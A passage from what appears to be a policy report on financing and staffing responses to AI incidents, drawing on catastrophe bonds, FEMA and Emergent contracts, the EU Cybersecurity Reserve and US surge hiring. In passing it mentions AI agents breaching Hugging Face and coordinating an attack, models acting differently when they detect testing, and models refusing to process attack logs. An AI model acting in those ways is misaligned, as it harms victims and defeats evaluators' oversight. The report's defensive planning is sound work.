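Jamaica's Ministry of Finance replied in its *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* that the bond was meant for a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall, and that Beryl met neither condition. The ministry has the stronger argument, since the bond was only the top layer of a $1.6 billion strategy and several other parts of it did pay. But people who had lost their roofs could hardly be expected to see that, and a trigger that the public doesn't understand can discredit the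 whole arrangement.

Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025. The World Bank (2025) announced on 7 November that the storm's pressure and path qualified Jamaica for the full $150 million. The calculation agent confirmed this nine days after landfall. The World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025) reports that a regional insurance pool also paid $70.8 million on a cyclone policy and $21.1 million on a heavy-rain policy. Having both policies helps because a storm with heavy rain can do great harm without very low pressure.

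A payout within nine days is fast for rebuilding a country but too slow for containing an AI agent. Jamaica could wait because it had other money for the first week.

Malawi had a worse experience in 2016 with drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that pays according to a computer model of rainfall and crops. Malawi's president declared a disaster in April, with millions of people short of food, but the model's estimate of the number affected was too low to trigger a payment. The model was based on a slower-growing maize than the one most farmers had planted. The agency corrected it and agreed in November to pay about $8 million. Beryl triggered no payout because the storm fell outside the agreed cover. In Malawi the formula measured a covered event wrongly, and a government can't discover that kind of error by reading the contract.

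### The pandemic bonds

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility for the world's poorest countries. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), it had a cash window, whose steering body could approve payments, and an insurance window, which paid by formula. From July 2017 the insurance window offered up to $425 million through bonds and similar contracts called swaps, with a $275 million class covering influenza and, in part, coronaviruses, and a $150 million class covering coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases.

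For COVID-19, the insurance would pay only if

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases on a rolling count, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- tests had confirmed more than 20% of the cases;
- cases in the covered countries were growing exponentially.

The insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020 because of its rule about deaths in a second country. Devex's *World Bank announces $12B for coronavirus response* describes the rule as requiring the disease to cross a border and kill at least 20 people in each of two countries. More than 2,200 people died in Congo, but only a handful of cases reached Uganda. The cash window, whose payments were left to people's judgment, paid $50 million in 2019, after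 $11.4 million for a smaller outbreak the year before.

COVID-19 met the last of the conditions, the growth test, in the week beginning 31 March 2020. The calculation agent needed another week of data to check this and reported in mid-April, about fifteen weeks after China had alerted the WHO to the first cluster of cases. On 27 April the facility divided $195.84 million among 64 countries. This was the most it could pay for a coronavirus, and consisted of all of the $150 million class and a sixth of the larger one. All the money had reached the countries by 30 September.

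The World Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, 0.62% of the world total. The money arrived before the worst of their epidemics. But tests were scarce in those countries, so the count must have missed many infections, and the 12-week wait would have delayed payment even if the data had been good. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) called the facility "slow and late".

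The insurance did well as a financial bet, returning 1.8 times the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that the payout exceeded all the public money invested in the facility. An insurance contract can thus be good value for its buyer and still fail to stop an outbreak early. The World Bank let the cover lapse in July 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021.

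The money also couldn't go to preparedness or to a neighbouring country that had no cases yet. Under an equivalent rule for AI, an organisation would receive money if agents had already broken into it, but not if it only ran the same vulnerable software.

### Basis risk in numbers

Basis risk includes missed emergencies and false alarms, and reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose a serious AI incident happens in 10% of years. A strict index detects 60% of these incidents and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other years. A loose index detects 90% but gives a false alarm in 10% of the other years.

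Suppose also that money paid on a false alarm is wasted, that missing a first payment of $1 million causes $10 million of extra harm because nobody investigates in time, and that missing a main payment of $50 million causes $100 million of extra harm.

| | Strict index | Loose index |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a missed incident | 4% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of a false payment | 1.8% | 9% |
| Expected yearly cost of errors, $1 million payment | $418,000 | $190,000 |
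| Expected yearly cost of errors, $50 million payment | $4.9 million | $5.5 million |

The loose index is better for the small payment and the strict one for the large payment. The figures are invented, and the result for the large payment is close enough that different assumptions would reverse it. The more robust conclusion is that funding for the first investigators needs a lower threshold than funding for the main response. WFP's two forecasts in Bangladesh worked on this principle, and the earlier, less certain one released money only for phone calls.

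### What an AI formula could measure

Several agencies can measure a hurricane's pressure, and nobody can change it to avoid a payout. No AI index is likely to be as reliable. Three candidates are worth testing: a match between a leaked file and a developer's records, a count of compromised systems, and a finding by an expert evaluator.

To help confirm a weight leak, a developer could deposit a cryptographic hash of each model's weights with a trusted body. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different code. If a suspicious file appears on a public site, anyone who downloads it can compute its hash and compare it with the deposited one. The check takes minutes once the download finishes, and a match is practically impossible to fake without having the weights.

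However, a thief could avoid a match by changing just one of the model's billions of numbers. People also often compress models to run them on cheaper machines, which would break the match unintentionally. Checkers could instead test whether most of the numbers are nearly the same, but that takes longer and the parties could dispute the result. The basis risk is large in both directions. A foreign intelligence service that keeps the stolen file to itself would never trigger payment, whereas the LLaMA leak of 2023 would have triggered it at once for a model that posed little danger. A developer might also leak an old model to collect the money, but this small risk disappears if the payout goes to a public response agency.

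A count of compromised systems would be a better payout trigger for agentic misuse, since the cost of responding rises with the number of victims. Security firms can scan the internet for signs of some attacks within a day. For other attacks, the count depends on victims' reports, much as the pandemic bonds depended on confirmed cases, and victims can take weeks to notice and report an attack. Attackers could stay below the threshold or inflate the count with their own machines. Victims might also have reasons to overreport or underreport the number of systems affected.

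The count also ignores how serious each intrusion is. Hijacking ten thousand home routers may do less harm than a breach of one hospital's patient records, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did serious damage inside essentially one organisation. Requiring proof of whose AI was responsible would make the formula worse, as it would have in the Hugging Face case. A formula that counted any fast-spreading intrusion, whatever its cause, would release money sooner and be harder to dispute.

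An evaluator's finding would come closest to measuring the danger. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could test whether a leaked model helps people build weapons or attack power grids, or whether an agent acted without instructions. But the payout formula would then depend on expert judgment. Testing needs computing power and access to the model, and it would usually take days. The developer may control that access, some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and an evaluator that works closely with developers may hesitate to announce bad news. The evaluator might also have to judge an incident that began in its own tests, as one did at the UK institute this year.

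Evaluators can do much of their time-consuming work before an incident by rating every leading model's dangerous abilities before release. A later file match would then only have to identify the model, and its rating would determine how much to pay out. Such a rating would have kept LLaMA from triggering a large payment. Ratings wouldn't help with secret thefts, or with control incidents, which no file or count describes well. Someone will have to decide those cases on incomplete evidence.

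### Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. A separate legal entity would hold investors' money, the developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, and a defined AI catastrophe would release the money for payouts. Independent auditors would score each developer's safety practices, and developers with poor scores would pay more.

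The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the cover a year and adds a charge of four to six times that for uncertainty, so a developer would pay 10 to 14% of the cover each year. That price is five to seven times the expected loss, compared with about 2.7 times for Jamaica. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide roughly $350 million to $500 million. The 2% is a guess, and if the true figure were 0.5%, the same price would be 20 to 28 times the expected loss.

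Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, say no such market has formed for failures of widely used models because there is "no accepted parametric trigger". A service outage or the withdrawal of a model may have little to do with what customers lose. They expect catastrophe bonds to appear fifth among six possible arrangements, ahead only of a government backstop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) sees a role for new capital structures, but considers disasters costing more than the low tens of billions of dollars all but uninsurable by private markets. A $500 million bond would cover only a small fraction of such a loss.

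AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes whether frontier AI can be insured at all as "hotly debated". The dispute is largely about the lack of past losses from which to set a price. Supporters of bonds reply that investors can price what insurers can't, and that a bond nobody wants to buy would be a warning about the risk. But a lack of buyers would be weak evidence, because investors might refuse simply because the trigger is vague or because an AI catastrophe would also hit their technology shares. Hurricane bonds appeal to investors precisely because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market.

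The safety incentive is the most attractive part of the idea, and it doesn't depend on fast payment, but a response team does. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that early bonds might use a technical trigger to move money into escrow and pay it out only after a court confirms liability. That could work for compensating victims, but a court case would take months or years, and forensic analysts would want to be paid long before it ended.

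## Audits of standby contracts

Responders need a supplier who has agreed to deliver, however quickly a fund pays. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress required FEMA to sign contracts for food, tarpaulins and other essentials before disasters, and auditors have since checked how well these advance contracts worked. Congressional investigators have also examined a much worse case, in which the US government paid a company to stay ready to make vaccines but the company wasn't ready.

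### What a buyer pays while nothing happens

Standby contracts differ mainly in what they cost in a year without a crisis.

| Form | What the buyer pays | If no crisis comes |
|---|---|---|
| Retainer | A fixed fee for being on call, then a rate for each hour worked | The fee is gone, unless the buyer may use the hours for something else |
| Reserved capacity | A regular fee to keep a factory or other facility available | The fee is gone, and the facility may stand idle |
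| Advance purchase | Part of the price up front, for a product the supplier may still be developing | The buyer usually still has to take the agreed quantity |
| Framework contract with task orders (IDIQ) | A guaranteed minimum, then agreed terms for each order up to a ceiling | The buyer owes only the minimum |

Cheaper standby contracts generally give the buyer a weaker claim on the supplier. A school might agree terms with a coach company and guarantee it one trip a year. That saves negotiation later, but the company won't keep a coach free in case the school needs one.

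Paying more up front doesn't guarantee delivery either. The European Union bought COVID-19 vaccines through advance purchase agreements, which helped manufacturers expand before anyone knew which vaccines would work. AstraZeneca then delivered far fewer doses in early 2021 than the EU expected. The contract required the company to use its "best reasonable efforts", and the two sides went to court over what that meant.

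### Tarpaulins within 96 hours

FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers, which clears debris and covers damaged roofs, committed about $4.5 billion through advance contracts after the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2018) that this was 56% of the two agencies' contract spending on those disasters. The contracts were useful to the agencies, but some failed when survivors needed the goods.

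In 2014 FEMA signed contracts with three small businesses for tarpaulins that people could put on their own roofs. It soon added a term calling for the suppliers to deliver up to 150,000 tarpaulins within 96 hours of an emergency order. But FEMA didn't expect small businesses to store that many for it, so it didn't enforce the deadline. It used the contracts to refill its own warehouses instead.

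After the 2017 hurricanes, FEMA signed new contracts for tarpaulins before it had placed orders under its existing advance contracts. It recorded in its files that the existing suppliers had reached capacity, but it later ordered tarpaulins from one of them, and another bid for the new work. Neither company that won a new contract delivered the tarpaulins FEMA required. FEMA hadn't told its contracting officers in its guidance to try the advance contracts first.

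FEMA ran short of meals when Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico because its suppliers had reached capacity for meals with particular nutritional standards after Hurricane Harvey a few weeks earlier. The agency had to relax the standards and buy again. Two of the existing suppliers won the new contracts at prices different from those they had already agreed. The contracting officer judged the new prices fair without comparing them with the old ones.

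Standby contracts also expire. FEMA's main contracts for helping disaster survivors ran out in May 2014, and the agency kept extending them or replacing them with stopgaps until May 2018 because it hadn't finished planning their replacements. A telecommunications contract lapsed for about six months, and by 2018 nobody at the agency could establish why. GAO found that at least 10 of the 72 FEMA advance contracts used in 2017 were stopgaps. The government can end up paying too much for stopgaps when it awards them without competition.

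FEMA's guidance allowed 240 to 300 days to award contracts of this size after officials finished the paperwork. A standby contract for AI incidents would need replacing more often. One written in 2021 would probably not have mentioned AI agents, and an agency that took four years to update it would be retaining people for the wrong job.

The Army Corps did better, with GAO finding no planning or management problems in the four Corps contracts it examined. The Corps covered only three services, compared with FEMA's 56 types of goods and services, and had started its programme two years before Katrina. Four contracts are too few to prove that a short list works better, but three kinds of contract are easier to keep current than 56.

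FEMA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations. U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 116-84* describes a 2019 bill that would have written them into law.

### Twenty-seven million dollars a month for readiness

In May 2020 the US health department agreed to reserve vaccine production capacity at three Maryland plants owned by Emergent BioSolutions. The contract eventually came to about $651 million, including work to expand the plants. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), a memo by Democratic staff in the House of Representatives, $542 million of this was for the reservation, at just over $27 million a month.

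Emergent credited the fee towards the cost of production if the government used the capacity, but the government couldn't carry unused capacity into later months. Emergent's finance chief told investors that the reservation itself involved "minimal costs", so the fee was mostly profit.

The contract required Emergent to keep its plants ready to manufacture to federal standards, but officials had reason to doubt that its Bayview plant in Baltimore could meet those standards. On 1 April 2020, almost eight weeks before the award, the department's biomedical agency found "substantial evidence" that the plant was breaking manufacturing rules. In June an adviser to the government's vaccine programme reported that most of the plant's large equipment was unsuitable for the new work and that staffing looked inadequate. Bayview had concentrated on research and development for more than eight years.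 Emergent later admitted that the plant first ran at full capacity during the pandemic.

Bayview made vaccine for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca, and in early 2021 workers contaminated a batch of one with material from the other. Johnson & Johnson's tests picked this up in March. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) attributes the loss of nearly 400 million doses to poor quality control:

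- about 240 million doses that had to be destroyed in late 2020 and early 2021;
- 60 million that expired while in quarantine;
- 90 million that the plant made after it had supposedly fixed its problems.

In August 2022 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis added another 135 million, for a total of about 525 million. Regulators released around 180 million doses made before production stopped.

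The government paid Emergent $330 million before it ended the contract in November 2021. It began withholding most of the monthly fee after learning of the contamination, but it never asked for the earlier payments back, because some of the vaccine was usable. To avoid a long legal fight, it ended the contract "for convenience", a term in US procurement law, rather than for the company's failure.

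These reports come from Democrats investigating a contract that a Republican administration signed, so the way they divide political blame may be partisan. Their account of the plant is much harder to dispute because it rests on Emergent's own emails, inspection reports and briefings from both vaccine companies. The totals include batches that workers abandoned partway through, so they overstate the number of finished doses wasted.

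A scheduled visit is a poor test of readiness. In February 2021, Emergent employees removed quality-warning tags from two containers about an hour before government inspectors toured the plant, then put tags back that evening. Under a retainer for AI forensics, the buyer could withhold part of the fee until the firm had answered an unannounced call-out with the promised number of analysts logged in and working on a practice case. This would catch a firm that had promised analysts it didn't employ, and it would be far cheaper than test runs at a vaccine plant.

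### Reserved factories in Europe

The European Union has since reserved vaccine capacity under a scheme called EU FAB. In June 2023 the European Commission signed contracts with manufacturers in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain to make up to 325 million doses a year in an emergency. The contracts cost up to €160 million a year, or roughly €0.50 for each dose of yearly capacity. In return, the companies keep equipment, trained staff and supplies ready and give the EU priority if it declares a need.

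EU FAB avoids two of the American contract's weaknesses. It spreads production over several sites and vaccine technologies, so one contaminated plant wouldn't stop all of it. The Commission also wants the capacity to be "ever-warm", meaning that the plants stay in working order. These measures should help, but no pandemic appears to have tested the contracts yet, and Emergent's capacity also looked adequate on paper before 2020.

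### A reserve of cybersecurity firms

The closest existing model for AI incidents is the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, in which private security firms agree in advance to help victims of serious cyberattacks. The EU's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), Regulation 2025/38, created the reserve. In August 2025 the European Commission gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, €36 million to run it (European Commission, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). The money comes from a 2025–2027 work programme, so it averages about €12 million a year for the whole Union.

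If a hospital is attacked, its national cyber authority or incident response team has to request help from the Reserve on its behalf. The request must explain what has happened, what help the hospital needs and what it has already tried. The EU's own computer emergency team can ask on behalf of EU institutions. Countries outside the EU can also apply if their agreement with the EU's digital funding programme allows it.

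ENISA must decide on requests from member states and EU institutions within 48 hours, but the analysts may arrive later. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents had taken over the servers well before a 48-hour deadline would have passed. The Reserve could still have helped with the investigation afterwards, but initial containment would have depended on people already working with the victim.

When several requests arrive together, ENISA ranks them by the severity of the incident, the importance of the victim and the risk that the incident will spread across borders. If requests tie, those from member states come first. National authorities may use the service only for organisations in listed critical sectors, which include hospitals, energy suppliers and cloud providers. AI developers aren't listed as a sector of their own. A hospital attacked by a developer's AI agents could therefore get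 help more easily than the developer, which is probably the right priority.

The most attractive feature is that the agency can convert unused expert days into preparedness work, such as exercises or training. If a contract covers 100 days and incidents use 30, the agency can convert the other 70. Bidders must state the conversion terms in their tenders. Under the retainer cost rule, conversion lowers the real price of keeping experts on standby. The difficulty is timing. Days converted in October aren't available for an attack in November, but if the agency waits until the last week of the contract, it may have too many days left to use well.

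The contracts are small. ENISA signed one for all EU institutions on 16 April 2026, worth at most €1.2 million over three years including renewals (ENISA, 2026). It ranks three firms, from Croatia, Romania and Belgium. The contract for Poland is capped at €900,000 over the same length of time, and that sum also pays for work under an older support programme (ENISA, 2026). Either sum would buy a useful amount of forensic work, but neither would pay for the computing that OpenAI's log search used.

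ENISA's normal procedure for buying such help from scratch "typically takes 8 months", or longer if a winning firm turns out to have owners outside the eligible countries (ENISA, 2026). ENISA cited this delay to justify using an emergency procedure in 2025 to find responders for Ukraine, which had suddenly lost other support, and for Moldova, which was about to hold elections. The Ukraine part of the tender drew four bidders, but ENISA closed it without choosing any of them and gave no specific reason.

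The European Commission didn't propose giving Ukraine formal access to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve until May 2026, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. The EU's member governments later agreed, according to Digital Watch's *EU extends Cybersecurity Reserve support to Ukraine*. At the time of the proposal, Moldova was the only non-EU country to have benefited from the Reserve. ENISA told Pisonero Hernández that it couldn't disclose which services it had provided or to whom. So the Reserve has been used at least once, but the public can't tell how quickly responders arrived or whether they helped.

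### What auditors can and can't see

Auditors are good at finding facts that leave a written record, such as what the government paid, when a contract lapsed, how late a delivery was, and how many doses failed a test. They can also expose bad terms, like the deadline that didn't bind FEMA's tarpaulin suppliers.

Finding out whether a contract made the response faster is harder. GAO didn't compare similar towns with and without advance contracts, so its evidence can't show how much longer survivors would have waited without the contracts. It looked closely at only 14 contracts, chosen partly for their high value, and it warns against generalising from them. Investigations like the one into Emergent start because something went wrong, so they miss standby contracts that worked without problems. Company disclosures about AI incidents have the opposite bias.

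Sometimes even the spending record is incomplete. GAO's *Disaster Contracting* counted about $9.5 billion in federal contracts for the 2017 disasters by the end of June 2018. On 30 June the government closed the codes it used to track spending on two of the hurricanes, less than a year after they hit, according to HSToday's summary of another GAO review. The code for Katrina had stayed open for 13 years. Because the 2017 codes closed so early, nobody knows what the contracts finally cost. An AI fund could avoid this by giving each incident a spending code and keeping it open until the defensive phase ends.

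### Buying AI help on call

LawAI's surge capacity report, which researchers at IAPS helped write, proposes three ways for the US government to contract for AI help in an emergency. Agencies could add crisis clauses to ordinary AI contracts that would let them reassign the contractor's experts to an emergency. The experts would already have clearances and access to government systems. Agencies could also sign zero-hour contracts, under which experts complete their clearance in advance and charge only for the hours they work. For larger needs, agencies could sign indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity (IDIQ) contracts with several companies, which would compete for each order.

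These arrangements differ greatly in speed. Experts told LawAI that an order under an existing IDIQ contract takes weeks, sometimes one to two months. That is much too slow to contain an attack, though it would suit the months of testing and patching after a weight leak. A zero-hour contract could bring in an expert within hours, but if it pays nothing for waiting, the expert has little reason to turn down other work. A small fee for a guaranteed response time would make the expert's commitment more believable.

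Forensic work is the easiest AI incident service to buy on standby. Security firms already sell retainers for it, and the buyer can specify how many analysts must start work and how soon. The contract should also name an AI model that will process attack logs, because Hugging Face lost time when commercial models refused to do so.

Model evaluation is harder to arrange, because the government would also need each leading developer to agree to provide access to its models at short notice. Evaluators' skills go out of date quickly, so it would make sense to spend their unused hours testing new models, much as the EU converts unused days.

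An agency that reserves computing power risks paying for idle machines. OpenAI's search used 3 million GPU hours. To finish a search that size in ten days, an agency would need 12,500 GPUs running around the clock. At an illustrative $2 per GPU per hour, the search would cost $6 million, but reserving the GPUs for a year would cost $219 million. Paying a cloud company for the right to interrupt other customers' work during an emergency would be much cheaper. Those customers would presumably want a discount for accepting that risk, and the agency would have to test that the company could free the GPUs in time.

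Contractors also can't replace the government's own experts. US rules bar them from making decisions for the government or directing federal employees, and LawAI notes that an agency must have staff able to judge contractors' work. Without such staff, a government would have to accept whatever its contractors recommended, even with excellent contracts.

### When the supplier caused the incident

The people who know most about a misbehaving model usually work for the company that built it. They can find its logs, explain its safeguards and shut down copies, so responders can't simply exclude them. But the company benefits if the investigation blames the user rather than the model. If the government has hired the company to investigate, it is paying for a report from a party that may itself be at fault.

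An independent firm should investigate the cause of an incident, while the developer should have a duty to preserve evidence and answer questions, set out in law or as a condition of selling to the government. The Cyber Solidarity Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to prove that their governance is unlikely to cause conflicts of interest. US procurement rules also address conflicts at the company level, but LawAI's discussion concentrates on suppliers gaining an unfair advantage in later contracts. A supplier investigating its own product is a different problem and needs its own clause.

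Such a clause must work before anyone knows who is responsible. Hugging Face spent days investigating without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's. If its standby contract had been with OpenAI, it might have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company responsible. An agency can reduce this risk by retaining two suppliers that have different owners and use different developers' models, and by keeping its own copy of the evidence from the start.

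Even apparently independent firms can have conflicts of interest. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI respond to the breach, so a victim that wanted to sue OpenAI might reasonably have preferred another investigator. METR relied on free access to OpenAI's models for its review. A buyer should know about such ties before an incident, though these two don't show that anyone's work was biased. Analysts may also own shares in an AI developer, and LawAI notes that the conflict rules for federal employees generally don't apply to contractors' staff.

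### Twenty clients and one hundred analysts

Suppose a forensic firm has 100 analysts and has promised up to 20 of them to each of 20 clients. Those promises total 400 analysts, but the firm can serve only five clients at once if each needs all 20. If each client has a 2% chance of calling in any week, and the calls are unrelated, the chance that more than five call in the same week is about one in 500,000. The firm is behaving reasonably, and sharing the analysts keeps the fee low for every client.

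The calculation fails if the clients all use the same vulnerable AI product. When agents start exploiting it, ten clients may ask for 200 analysts on the same morning. FEMA's meal suppliers had a milder version of this problem when hurricanes arrived a few weeks apart, but a spreading AI attack could hit many clients with no gap between them.

Signing with more firms helps only if they use different people. In ENISA's contract for EU institutions, the Romanian company expects to subcontract 80% of the work and the Belgian one 35%. Their subcontractors may well be different, but a buyer has to check, because several firms can rely on the same small team. The buyer should also ask how many other clients can call on the same analysts and which clients get priority.

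A government could pay extra for exclusive analysts, whom the firm can't promise to other clients. At the earlier illustrative price of $50,000 per responder a year, shared retainers for 20 people would cost $1 million. Exclusive retainers would cost far more, perhaps close to full salaries, unless the analysts did other government work in quiet periods. It probably makes sense to buy exclusivity for the handful of people needed in the first hours and to share the rest. The contracts would also need a ranking rule like the EU's, so that during a wave of attacks on hospitals the firm doesn't send its analysts to whichever client pays most.

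## Staffing data and interviews on bringing in experts quickly

An agency that relies on contractors still needs its own staff to judge their work, and few agencies have enough of these staff for a serious AI incident. One solution is to hire outside experts for a few days or weeks. In November 2025, researchers at IAPS, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published the surge capacity report quoted earlier, which examines how quickly the US government could hire such experts.

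### Eight kinds of expert

The researchers interviewed current and former officials, as well as specialists in industry, universities and nonprofit organisations, and combined the interviews with public documents. They sort AI security talent into eight categories:

- safety research, to understand and control how a model behaves;
- evaluation and red-teaming, to find a model's dangerous abilities and trace its harmful outputs;
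- multi-agent safety, to stop groups of agents from colluding or setting one another off;
- engineering and hardware, to monitor running models and shut them down;
- adversarial defence, to remove backdoors and other sabotage from models;
- application security, to block malicious prompts and protect the software around a model;
- data forensics, to trace contaminated training data;
- risk governance, to check security controls against official standards.

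A longer table in the appendix adds a ninth category, security engineering, which covers data centres, access controls and the storage of weights. An agency may need these specialists first after a weight leak. The multi-agent category may have looked speculative in 2025, eight months before hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack through a message board.

The categories describe skills, and one person may have several. Interviewees said people with first-rate knowledge of both AI and a second field, such as biology, are extremely rare. They are valuable in a crisis because most crises end before specialists from different fields can learn one another's technical language.

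### Where they work

According to LawAI and its partners, the government's AI teams are often small and overextended. CAISI had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, but a number of them soon left. The leading AI companies, by contrast, employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also describes technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of companies. It adds that these companies lack expertise in national security, so their engineers would need to work with experienced officials.

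Other experts are easier to borrow. Federally funded research centres, such as RAND and MITRE, already work for the government and have many staff with security clearances. Universities have doctoral students who don't yet own shares in an AI company, but they are scattered across many departments and often aren't US citizens. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR have rare skills but small teams.

Most experts almost certainly work outside government, but nobody has counted them. Interviewees said that the government has no full list of its own cleared AI specialists and that companies are reluctant to describe theirs. The researchers call any map of outside talent a best guess.

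Interviews can identify obstacles people have met, but they are a poor way to measure how common those obstacles are. People who agree to discuss emergency hiring may also be unusually worried about it. More importantly, the interviews don't establish how many experts an incident would require. Three outside investigators learned a great deal about the Hugging Face breach in six days at OpenAI's offices. If most incidents need only a few people, the government's problem is reaching the right experts rather than a general shortage of them.

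### Three hiring routes and their gaps

The researchers looked for hiring routes that skip the usual open competition and allow people to work only when needed. Three stood out.

| Route | Who can join | Who pays | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Agency and lender negotiate; the lender may pay everything | Excludes for-profit companies |
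| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone with the skills | Agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, unless the expert waives pay | Excludes work that regular employees do |
| Schedule A | Usually anyone | Agency pays the full government salary | No cost sharing; some appointments are very short |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow people at little or no cost. The agency could borrow an evaluator from METR, but not an engineer from Anthropic or Google. It must sign an agreement with each lending organisation, and the first agreement can take lawyers days or weeks to negotiate. It also can't certify a new organisation as eligible until it has a specific candidate from it.

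Expert and consultant appointments are open to company staff, but the rules forbid agencies from using them to cover staff shortages. Suppose an agency has three analysts who examine AI logs and suddenly needs thirty. It can't hire 27 consultants to do the same job. It would have to define a different task for them, and its internal reviewers would have to agree that the task was different.

Schedule A, a collection of exceptions to normal hiring rules, includes one for a "critical hiring need" that allows a 30-day appointment with one 30-day extension. That would cover the containment phase and the first weeks of defence. The researchers think an agency could conceivably use it within days or a couple of weeks. But the agency can't share the cost of the salary with the expert's employer, and the salary is far below what a leading AI company pays.

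The estimate of three to six months for these routes deserves some caution. It comes largely from a guide to ordinary hiring under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, which suggests that Schedule A takes about as long. The guide is good evidence that the government hires slowly when nobody is in a hurry, but it doesn't measure how fast an agency would move with the president's attention. Even so, new staff normally wait a few more weeks for passes, computers and access to files, and an agency that has never rushed these steps would probably make mistakes.

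All three routes let an agency hire people in advance and call on them later, much like the zero-hour contracts described above, so most of the hiring delay comes before the incident.

### Clearances, shares and reluctant employers

A Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little useful work. Agencies may also take weeks to accept a clearance from another agency.

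Non-citizens generally can't get a security clearance, though they can sometimes get limited access. This rules out much of the field, since non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Agencies also often reject applicants who have used illegal drugs in the past year, including marijuana that was legal in their state.

An agency can avoid some of these problems by dividing up the work. Testing a leaked model on an isolated computer or reading a hospital's logs doesn't necessarily require classified information, so experts without clearances could do it while a few cleared colleagues compared the results with intelligence reports. The Institute for Law & AI and its partners studied only US citizens because they expected serious crises to involve secrets. Their findings therefore matter more for theft by a foreign government than for an accident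 at a company.

Company shares create a harder problem. Federal criminal law bars government employees from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests. An OpenAI engineer with stock options could hardly advise the government on whether to shut down OpenAI's main product, and few people would sell their shares to do two weeks of public service.

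Agencies can ease the rules by designating experts as Special Government Employees, who may serve up to 130 days a year and keep their outside salaries. But these experts still can't help decide matters that affect their own finances unless the agency grants a waiver. This seems right, although it means the people who know a model best often can't advise on it.

Employers may also refuse to lend their staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an employer can end an assignment at any time, and one expert told the researchers that universities can be hard to persuade even in quiet periods with plenty of notice. During an AI incident, every developer would want its security staff to check its own systems. OpenAI drew on teams from across the company in July 2026 and would have had few people to spare.

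The exception is a company whose model may have caused the incident. It has a strong reason to offer help, because taking part in the official response could protect its reputation. Such companies might therefore make the most generous offers, and the government should be most careful about accepting them.

### A reserve of AI experts

The researchers propose a National AI Reserve Corps to overcome these obstacles. It would recruit experts by skill from across the field and complete their clearance and ethics checks before any incident. Reservists would keep their normal jobs until an agency needed them, then serve briefly as Special Government Employees.

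The government could pay reservists at its normal rates, or Congress could allow higher pay. Employers could make up the difference from reservists' usual salaries, and the law would protect their jobs as it protects those of military reservists. Former officials warned that civilians from different institutions easily get confused about who is in charge, so the researchers suggest joint exercises about twice a year, perhaps alongside big AI conferences that many reservists already attend.

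They compare four possible homes:

- The White House has prestige, but it is mainly a policy office and a new president might drop the programme.
- The Department of Energy has scientists and strong links with universities, but emergency response isn't its main job.
- The Department of Homeland Security has experience of emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies said that they would be less willing to work for it.
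- NIST has CAISI's expertise, but CAISI is small and has little experience of crises.

Different agencies could recruit and deploy the reservists. For example, NIST could choose and test them while the Department of Homeland Security ran deployments, which might stop the department's poor reputation from deterring recruits. This would add a handover between agencies, which officials would have to practise.

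Pay and security clearances would be a small part of the cost of responding to an incident. A salary of $163,000 comes to about $630 per working day, so 20 reservists would cost roughly $125,000 for two weeks. A first Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000. By comparison, the computing for OpenAI's log search cost an estimated $4 million or more.

It is more difficult to make sure that enough people come. Suppose an agency needs 20 reservists on the first day. If 60% of those it has enrolled are free to travel or log in, half of the free ones have an employer who agrees, and 70% of the rest have no conflict of interest, then

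share available = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21%.

The agency would have to enrol about 95 people to get 20. Those percentages are invented, but multiplying them shows why a long list of names can produce a small team. The team could be much smaller if half the reservists worked for the developer whose model caused the incident, since they would all drop out at once.

### What existing reserves have managed

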